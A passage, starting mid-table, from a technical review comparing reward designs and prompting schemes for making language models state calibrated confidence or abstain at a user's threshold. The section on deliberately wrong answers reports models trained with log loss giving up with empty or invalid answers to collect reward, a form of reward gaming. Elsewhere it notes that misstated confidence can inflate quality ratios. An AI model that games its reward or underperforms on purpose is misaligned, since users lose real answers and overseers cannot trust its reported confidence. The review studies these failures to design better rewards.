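| 1-or-0 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
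| 1-or-0 reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| RLCR with log loss instead of Brier | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the 1-or-0 reward, and accuracy was almost the same. The gain was smaller for a newer 8-billion-parameter model, whose error on HotpotQA was 0.23 instead of 0.36.

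RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA helps users less than the calibration error suggests. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% would have a Brier score of about 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. Most of the gain therefore came from lowering confidence overall, and only a little came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 could still badly mislead someone who relied on the stated confidence.

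### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

Without a reward for correctness (last row of the table), the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but useless.

A reward for correctness prevents this only if it is large enough relative to the penalty. Suppose the reward is y − S(q, y), where S is a proper score. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

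$$W(p)=p-p\,S(p,1)-(1-p)\,S(p,0),\qquad W'(p)=1-S(p,1)+S(p,0).$$

The other terms in the slope cancel because S is proper. For the Brier score the slope is 2p, which is never negative. For log loss it is 1 − ln((1−p)/p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.27, so an answer that is more likely to be correct can have a lower expected reward when the question is hard. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 has a reward of almost 0. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

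Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a simple game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer. With log loss, it did so almost every time. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time.

They saw no such collapse on HotpotQA, but Tan, Lin and colleagues found it on ordinary datasets in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different rewards and grouped the test questions by difficulty. The HotpotQA questions in this table had some source paragraphs removed at random. The second column gives a threshold for the chance of being correct, below which a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than a real attempt. The others give accuracy in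 percent.

| Penalty subtracted from the 1-or-0 reward | Wrong answer pays below | Mathematics, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 53.1 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier score | never | 51.1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Twice the Brier score | 0.50 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Log loss | 0.65 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.19 × log loss | 0.013 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |

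As the theory predicts, the model gave up most often on the hard questions, where honest attempts were seldom rewarded. The mathematics questions come from DeepMath, which is so difficult that the model got only about half of even the easy group right. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested on HotpotQA with no paragraphs removed, log loss lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. That may help explain why Damani and colleagues saw no collapse, since their HotpotQA test also included all the relevant paragraphs. They suggest that model size matters too.

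Log loss is therefore usable if its weight is small or the developer caps the stated confidence away from 0 and 1. Without a cap, even the small weight in the last row rewards giving up on questions with less than a 1.3% chance of success, but Tan and colleagues saw no sign of this happening.

### Scoring the confidence after the answer

Another way to remove this incentive is to apply the score only to the text that states the confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried this on a model already trained for accuracy, its accuracy stayed at 62% and its calibration error was 0.08.

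Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, they look at the probability it gives to each number from 0 to 100 as its next token. If the probability of writing the number i is rᵢ, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} r_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

This loss is the average Brier score over the numbers the model might write. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number closest to the true chance of being correct. If that chance is two-thirds, the model should always write 67. Each training case adjusts all 101 probabilities at once, so the developer doesn't have to sample several confidence statements and compare their rewards.

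Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA. Calibration error on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen. Average calibration error across HotpotQA and four other datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen. The method improves the models' stated confidence but does not improve their answers.

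In a simpler setting, reinforcement learning can optimize the Brier score. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives each of several listed options a probability. Suppose reinforcement learning samples an option, and the reward is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, minus the probability the model gave it. On average, each step then moves the model in the same direction as training directly on the Brier score, but half as far. If the developer knows the right option, training directly on the score avoids the noise from sampling. Reinforcement learning is needed when the developer can see only the result of the chosen option, such as whether the office that received a letter was the right one.

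### Deriving the reward from unknown users

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) starts from users instead of a score. A user with threshold t sees the answer if the stated confidence is at least t and "I don't know" otherwise. The reward is 1 for showing a correct answer, −1 for showing a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. If the answer has probability p of being correct, showing it earns 2p − 1 on average, which is better than abstaining exactly when p is above t.

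The developer doesn't know t, so Wu, Liu and colleagues average the reward over a prior distribution of thresholds. This applies the result that proper scores are averages over users. The calculation below uses a uniform prior and a stated confidence of 70%.

| Users | Share of users | Reward if the answer is correct | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds below 0.7 (see the answer) | 70% | 1 | −1 |
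| Thresholds above 0.7 (see "I don't know") | 30% | 0.7 on average | 0.7 on average |
| All users | 100% | 0.91 | −0.49 |

The totals equal 1 − (1 − 0.7)² and −0.7², which are the rewards in RLCR. If the true chance is 70%, the expected reward is 0.49. Stating 90% would lower it to 0.45, because users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 would see answers they should have ignored.

Wu, Liu and colleagues also tried a prior concentrated near 0 and 1, with density proportional to 1/(t(1−t)) and the extreme ends cut off, which produces a capped form of log loss. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. The last two columns of the table give the ratio of correct to wrong answers when users with evenly spread thresholds see only answers whose stated confidence is above their thresholds, divided by the ratio when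 they see every answer.

| Training reward | Accuracy, 2024 | Accuracy, 2025 | Calibration error, 2024 | Calibration error, 2025 | Rise in ratio, 2024 | Rise in ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.5% | 60.8% | 0.223 | 0.301 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Uniform prior | 75.5% | 62.1% | 0.032 | 0.077 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Prior concentrated at the extremes | 70.1% | 63.8% | 0.075 | 0.084 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

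The model trained with the uniform prior was better calibrated, and the model trained with the extreme prior filtered out more wrong answers. But the two models were also trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the prior may not explain the whole difference.

The ratio of correct to wrong answers is also a poor guide to users' welfare because a model can raise it by misstating its confidence. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a set, and a 20% chance in the other half. If it states these chances honestly, users see about 2.1 correct answers for each wrong one. If it states 0% instead of 20%, the ratio rises to 4, but users with thresholds below 20% lose answers they would have wanted.

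The training also carried over poorly to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The uniform prior reduced calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46, but the model was right only 6% of the time, and its stated confidence was still far too high for almost any user.

### The same uniform prior with different stakes

A uniform prior doesn't determine a score until the developer also decides how much each user has at stake. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, give every user 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. The best decision for each threshold is the same as before, but a user with a threshold of 0.99 now loses 99 from a wrong answer. Averaging over thresholds gives the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). For a stated confidence q, it is

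$$q\ \text{ if the answer is correct},\qquad -\int_0^q\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=q+\ln(1-q)\ \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

In the earlier formula for proper scores, this corresponds to a weight of 1/(1−c) on threshold c.

| Threshold | Weight in Brier score | Weight in log loss | Weight in BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 101 | 100 |

BAS and log loss both give great weight to cautious users such as the pharmacist, but only log loss also gives great weight to users with very low thresholds. BAS therefore penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true chance is 70%, the BAS penalty is 0.130 for stating 90% and 0.047 for stating 50%, whereas the Brier penalty is 0.04 for both.

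Tan and colleagues used the same formula as a training reward and called it the Brier-log hybrid. It behaves like half the RLCR reward when confidence is low and like log loss when confidence is close to 1. It always rewards an honest attempt more than a deliberately wrong answer. Tan and colleagues also built a series of rewards that ranged from lenient to severe on overconfidence. Across most of their datasets and three small models, the more severe rewards produced less overconfident models. The 3-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on one set of mathematics problems when trained with either RLCR's reward or the hybrid.

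On DeepMath, training with the hybrid gave 33% accuracy on the easy questions, compared with 51% for RLCR's reward. On the other datasets, its accuracy was within three points of training for correctness alone. The low DeepMath accuracy may be partly because the hybrid gives little reward for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 10% increases the expected reward by 0.1 under the 1-or-0 reward, 0.01 under RLCR and only 0.005 under the hybrid.

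### Where BAS and calibration error disagree

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues used BAS to evaluate twelve existing models, many of which have since been replaced. A user who ignores the model gets 0, so a negative score means users would do better on average by ignoring it. All twelve models scored above zero on medical exam questions and below zero on SimpleQA.

| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | BAS |
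|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 19.4% | 68.1% | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 68.8% | −1.26 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 82.6% | −1.63 |

Llama 3.3 has the lowest calibration error of these three but by far the worst BAS, because it gave many wrong answers with close to 100% confidence. For example, suppose two models are each right 20% of the time. One always states 90%, and the other states 99.9% on half the questions and 80.1% on the rest, with the same accuracy on both halves. Both have a calibration error of 70%, but the first has a BAS of −0.94 and the second has a BAS of −2.51.

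A small group of users can dominate the BAS score. A wrong answer at 99.9% confidence scores −5.9, and the 1% of users with thresholds above 0.99 account for 2.3 of that. A single wrong answer at 100% would make the average negative infinity, so the score also depends on how the evaluator caps confidence. A developer whose users are mostly students would have little reason to choose a model by BAS.

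The two measures also disagree about models that are calibrated but uninformative. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues recalibrated GPT-4o mini's confidence on SimpleQA with isotonic regression, which reduced its calibration error from 89% to 4% and raised its BAS from −3.86 to 0.001. The recalibrated model no longer harmed users, but using it was barely better than ignoring it.

### A comparison nobody has made

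None of these experiments trains the same model under several scores and then measures the losses of users with different thresholds. Tan and colleagues' training comes closest to this, but they report accuracy, calibration and Brier-based measures. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues measure users' utility, but for models that other developers had trained.

A suitable experiment would train the same starting model with each reward, including RLCR's, the hybrid and a capped log loss, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and questions. For each trained model, the researchers would plot users' average loss at every threshold, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They would need many test questions, because rare, confident mistakes are the main source of differences for users with thresholds near 0.99. If the weights on different thresholds matter in practice, the hybrid should do better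 than RLCR for those users and worse for users with low thresholds. If the curves are nearly the same, the choice among rewards that never favor a wrong answer matters little, and developers could pick the one that trains most reliably.

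## Should a language model state a probability or apply the user's threshold itself?

The pharmacist checking a dose, who has a 99% threshold, can ask a language model to state its confidence, then compare that number with 99% or have ordinary software do so. Rewards such as RLCR train models to state their confidence. Alternatively, the pharmacist can put the threshold in the prompt, and the model replies with either an answer or "I don't know". People then don't have to handle probabilities, and this approach suits software agents that act without a person checking each step. But the model has to apply the threshold correctly as well as estimate the probability.

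### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the threshold in tests of language models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so they encourage guessing just as the 1-or-0 reward does. They would add an instruction to each question telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1−t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

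$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

Whatever the user's stated threshold t, the best rule is to give the answer if its probability of being correct exceeds t and abstain otherwise, so one model can be best for both the pharmacist and the student practicing for a quiz. Without a stated threshold, no model can be best for both unless it is always right. For example, the student wants to see an answer that has a 70% chance of being correct, but the pharmacist doesn't.

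A model that knows the user's threshold could also adjust how specific its answer is. If asked for someone's birthday, it might be 20% sure of a date but 90% sure that the birthday is in autumn, so it could give the date to a user with a low threshold and the season to a user with a high one. A rule applied outside the model can only show or hide the date. However, the score would need to give more points for precise answers, or the vaguer answer would be best at every threshold.

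### Do models already respond to the stakes?

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models similar scoring rules, with penalties for a wrong answer ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% confident, and at 100, only if it is more than 99% confident. The models kept answering almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that they mostly got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

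Wang and colleagues then applied an external rule that showed an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold. The table gives average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, scaled so that a wrong answer loses about 1 point.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with the external rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
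| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule recovered between 40% and 99% of the points that each of the ten models compared had lost. Every model still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because its stated confidence was too high. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

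Even a model that abstains often may not be following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a prompt line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was correct. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that in a later case study by Kalai's team, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% all of them would have scored higher by never answering.

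Confidence does influence models' decisions, however. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. The models tended to abstain on questions where their confidence had been low. Adding a pattern of internal activity typical of confident answers to one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, made it abstain less, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more.

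The models also responded to thresholds when prompted to choose an answer, rate their confidence and then compare it with the threshold, but they didn't follow the thresholds closely. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions in that study at a threshold of 10%, even though a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

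Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to train a model to follow thresholds directly before they turned to stated confidence. They put a random threshold between 0 and 1 in each training prompt and used Kalai and colleagues' score as the reward. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, even at 0, where it should always answer. The researchers attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

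In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to two more specific problems, which their method, RLEC, corrects. The training algorithm, GRPO, calculates a response's training signal by subtracting the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt from the response's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers and six abstentions. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%, but after the division its training signal is −1.73 in both cases. The threshold still has some effect only in groups that include correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups are rare. RLEC leaves out the division, so the signals in the example become −0.75 and −6.75.

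The other problem is that the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a few prompts with high thresholds can dominate training. RLEC multiplies every reward by (1−t)^b, which doesn't change whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected reward. With b = 1, a correct answer earns 1−t and a wrong one loses t. When He and colleagues kept b at 0, abstention rates swung sharply during training, and when they kept it at 1, the model didn't learn to distinguish thresholds. They therefore raise b gradually from 0 to 1. They also train only on thresholds up to 90%.

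On average across eight benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and 49% at a threshold of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which is well short of 90%. On competition mathematics, abstention rose steadily as the threshold increased in steps of one percentage point, and it kept rising up to a threshold of 95%, beyond the range used in training.

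RLEC and RLCR have closely related goals, since the average RLEC reward is exactly half the RLCR reward when b = 1 and thresholds are evenly spread. He et al. compared the two methods, applying an external rule to the RLCR model's stated confidence. In the table, the shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy fell below the threshold t. The score is 1−t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

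| Model size | Method | Accuracy if it must answer | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | RLCR with external rule | 46.4% | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| 4 billion | RLEC | 46.6% | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| 30 billion | RLCR with external rule | 52.1% | 0.092 | 0.146 |
| 30 billion | RLEC | 52.4% | 0.083 | 0.188 |

For the larger model, RLEC's higher score comes almost entirely from three benchmarks of factual knowledge. RLCR did slightly better on four of the other five. The two methods also made errors at similar rates when they answered the same share of questions. RLEC's advantage may therefore come mostly from its cutoff between answering and abstaining. The comparison used RLCR's raw confidence, which came only in steps of 10%, and recalibrating it might improve RLCR's cutoff too.

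Training was less successful in a smaller experiment. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 504 questions. They used the same reward as RLEC with b fixed at 1, the setting that failed for He and colleagues. When the threshold was raised from 65% to 85%, the share of questions the model answered fell by only about two percentage points.

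Terven and colleagues had clearer results with a separate selector, which they trained to estimate whether the original model's answer was correct. An external rule then compared the estimate with the threshold. Such a rule applies the threshold exactly but can't correct a bad probability. On trivia questions, this system answered 30.9% of the time, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong. When the rule used the original model's recalibrated confidence instead, the system answered 20.2% of the time, and 23.0% of its answers were wrong. On a second dataset, however, the selector scored worse than never answering. Moon found the same weakness after recalibrating confidence on one set of trivia questions and applying the recalibration to another.

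Training a model to apply the threshold can also make its decisions depend on irrelevant wording. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds, and at a 75% threshold it answered only 1% of questions. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93%. Training on more thresholds made the decisions more consistent but didn't fix this. Moon used supervised fine-tuning, so RLEC may be more robust, but He and colleagues' main tests vary the threshold and not the wording around it.

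### Keeping the probability separate from the costs

Many decisions involve more than whether to show an answer. Suppose a college is deciding whether to offer a student extra support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The college should offer support if the student's chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

A language model that applies the user's threshold itself can go wrong by changing its probability when it learns the costs, or by choosing an action that doesn't follow from its probability. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, measured these mistakes separately in six small models. They first asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone and averaged five replies. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence with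 one of five pairs of costs, framed in one of eight ways, such as an insurance purchase or a bet.

When the models replied without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. Mentioning the costs also shifted the probabilities they stated by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. Someone who wants only a probability should ask for it before mentioning the costs.

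Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to repeat its own earlier probability and choose the action that followed from it. For models that replied directly, the shift in probability fell to between 2 and 12 points. Three models that learned to write out the calculation chose the wrong action less than 2% of the time when the framing was familiar. Unfamiliar kinds of payoff were harder, and three of the trained models did worse on them than their untrained versions with step-by-step reasoning. The tests measure coherence, not accuracy, so a model passes if it reports a 5% risk and acts accordingly, even when the true risk is 60%.

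Users may also forget to mention a cost. In another test, half of the prompts replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length. Before fine-tuning, models that replied directly could correctly identify which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to 85% for one model and at least 93% for the others.

The researchers used these fine-tuned models as gates. If a cost was missing, the gate reported a probability, named the missing cost and made no decision. Otherwise it passed the case to a model trained only to decide. For five of the six models, this combination was more accurate than a single model trained to do both jobs, and it gave the right overall response in 88% to 99% of cases.

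### Reports written as prose

A language model's report is often a paragraph containing several claims. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge such text by its effect on readers. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text go on to make calibrated forecasts, as when doctors estimate the chance of a diagnosis from a model's case notes. The training works as follows:

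1. Sample many paragraphs from the model on the same topic. Another language model merges them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears.
2. Fine-tune the original model on these merged paragraphs, so that it learns to express confidence.
3. Take a trivia question with a known answer, and ask the model for a paragraph about the topic.
4. Give the question and the paragraph to a "surrogate reader", a system trained to find the possible answers in the text and assign each a probability.
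5. Reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate reader gives to the correct answer, then repeat from step 3.

Earlier, log loss rewarded some models for deliberately wrong answers. That strategy doesn't work here because the reader forecasts the answer to the question, not whether the model's own answer is correct. A false or empty paragraph makes the reader less likely to give the correct answer a high probability.

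Band and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for linguistic calibration and compared it with one trained for factual accuracy. People who read the linguistically calibrated model's text made forecasts that were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. Simulated readers showed a similar benefit on science and biomedical questions. The model's claims were also better calibrated when it wrote biographies, which were not part of its training. But the readers were told to ignore what they already knew. In practice, people combine a text with their own knowledge, and they may disagree about what "fairly sure" means.

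If a task has only a few possible answers, a developer can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) samples 20 free-text replies and converts each into one of these answers, so that "Definitely a five" becomes 5. Each answer's share of the replies is taken as the model's probability for it. A correction fitted to labeled cases makes these probabilities approximately calibrated, and the system then picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. If the correction is exact, no other rule that uses only the model's original probabilities can do better on average.

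When Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two sentences, the correction reduced its average error from 1.01 to 0.65 points. When the model chose between using a tool, asking for more information and abstaining, the correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 74.4%. Tomov and colleagues also tested decisions about whether to answer, using a threshold of 25%. Because the models were overconfident, the corrected system answered only when the original probability was above about 70%. On SimpleQA, this raised the model's score from −0.19 to 0, which is the same score it would get by never answering.

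Tomov and colleagues define task calibration error as the extra loss from acting on the uncorrected probabilities. This error predicted well how much the correction would help, while expected calibration error mostly did not. People with different losses can share one correction, but each task needs its own correction, fitted to labeled cases.

### Privacy, audits and misstated stakes

Putting a threshold in the prompt, unlike asking for a probability, reveals the ratio between the user's costs, which could matter to an insurer using another company's model. The insurer could hide its threshold by asking the same question at many thresholds, but this takes more queries and works only if the model's decisions are consistent. One of the models Moon tested made inconsistent decisions on 40% of questions, such as abstaining at one threshold but answering at a higher one.

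Stated probabilities also make mistakes easier to trace. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 60% of the time, the model's probabilities are wrong. If the probabilities are accurate and the user still gets poor results, the threshold may be wrong. When a model replies "I don't know", an auditor can't tell whether it put the chance of being right at 10% or 89%, or whether the answer it withheld was correct.

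The average accuracy of a model's answers isn't enough to tell whether it applied the user's threshold correctly. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and a model gives ten answers that each have a 99% chance of being right and ten that each have an 85% chance. Their expected accuracy is 92%, but the model should have withheld the ten with an 85% chance.

People can easily misstate the stakes. Kalai and colleagues' paper lists a penalty of 2 points for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%. Suppose a user needs a threshold of 90% but enters 50%, and the system shows an answer with a 60% chance of being right. If this user gains 0.1 from a correct answer and loses 0.9 from a wrong one, relying on the answer has an expected value of −0.3. The error does the same damage whether the model or an external rule applies the threshold, but a user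 who can see the 60% can change their mind as soon as they notice the mistake. Yamin and colleagues' gate would detect missing stakes but not misstated ones.

### An experiment to compare the designs

Researchers could train one copy of a model with RLEC and another with RLCR on the same questions, then apply an external rule to the RLCR copy's stated confidence both before and after recalibration. Labeled cases used for recalibration should count toward that copy's training data, so that both methods use the same total.

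Tests should cover thresholds from 10% to 99% on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Prompts should express the stakes as percentages, penalties and ordinary descriptions, and some should include irrelevant instructions. Researchers would compare users' average losses at each threshold and record the answers the models withheld, to check whether they were right to abstain.

Users would lose nothing by asking for a probability if the external rule did as well as RLEC after recalibration. If RLEC still did better, including on unfamiliar subjects and with reworded prompts, users willing to reveal their threshold could reasonably let the model apply it.
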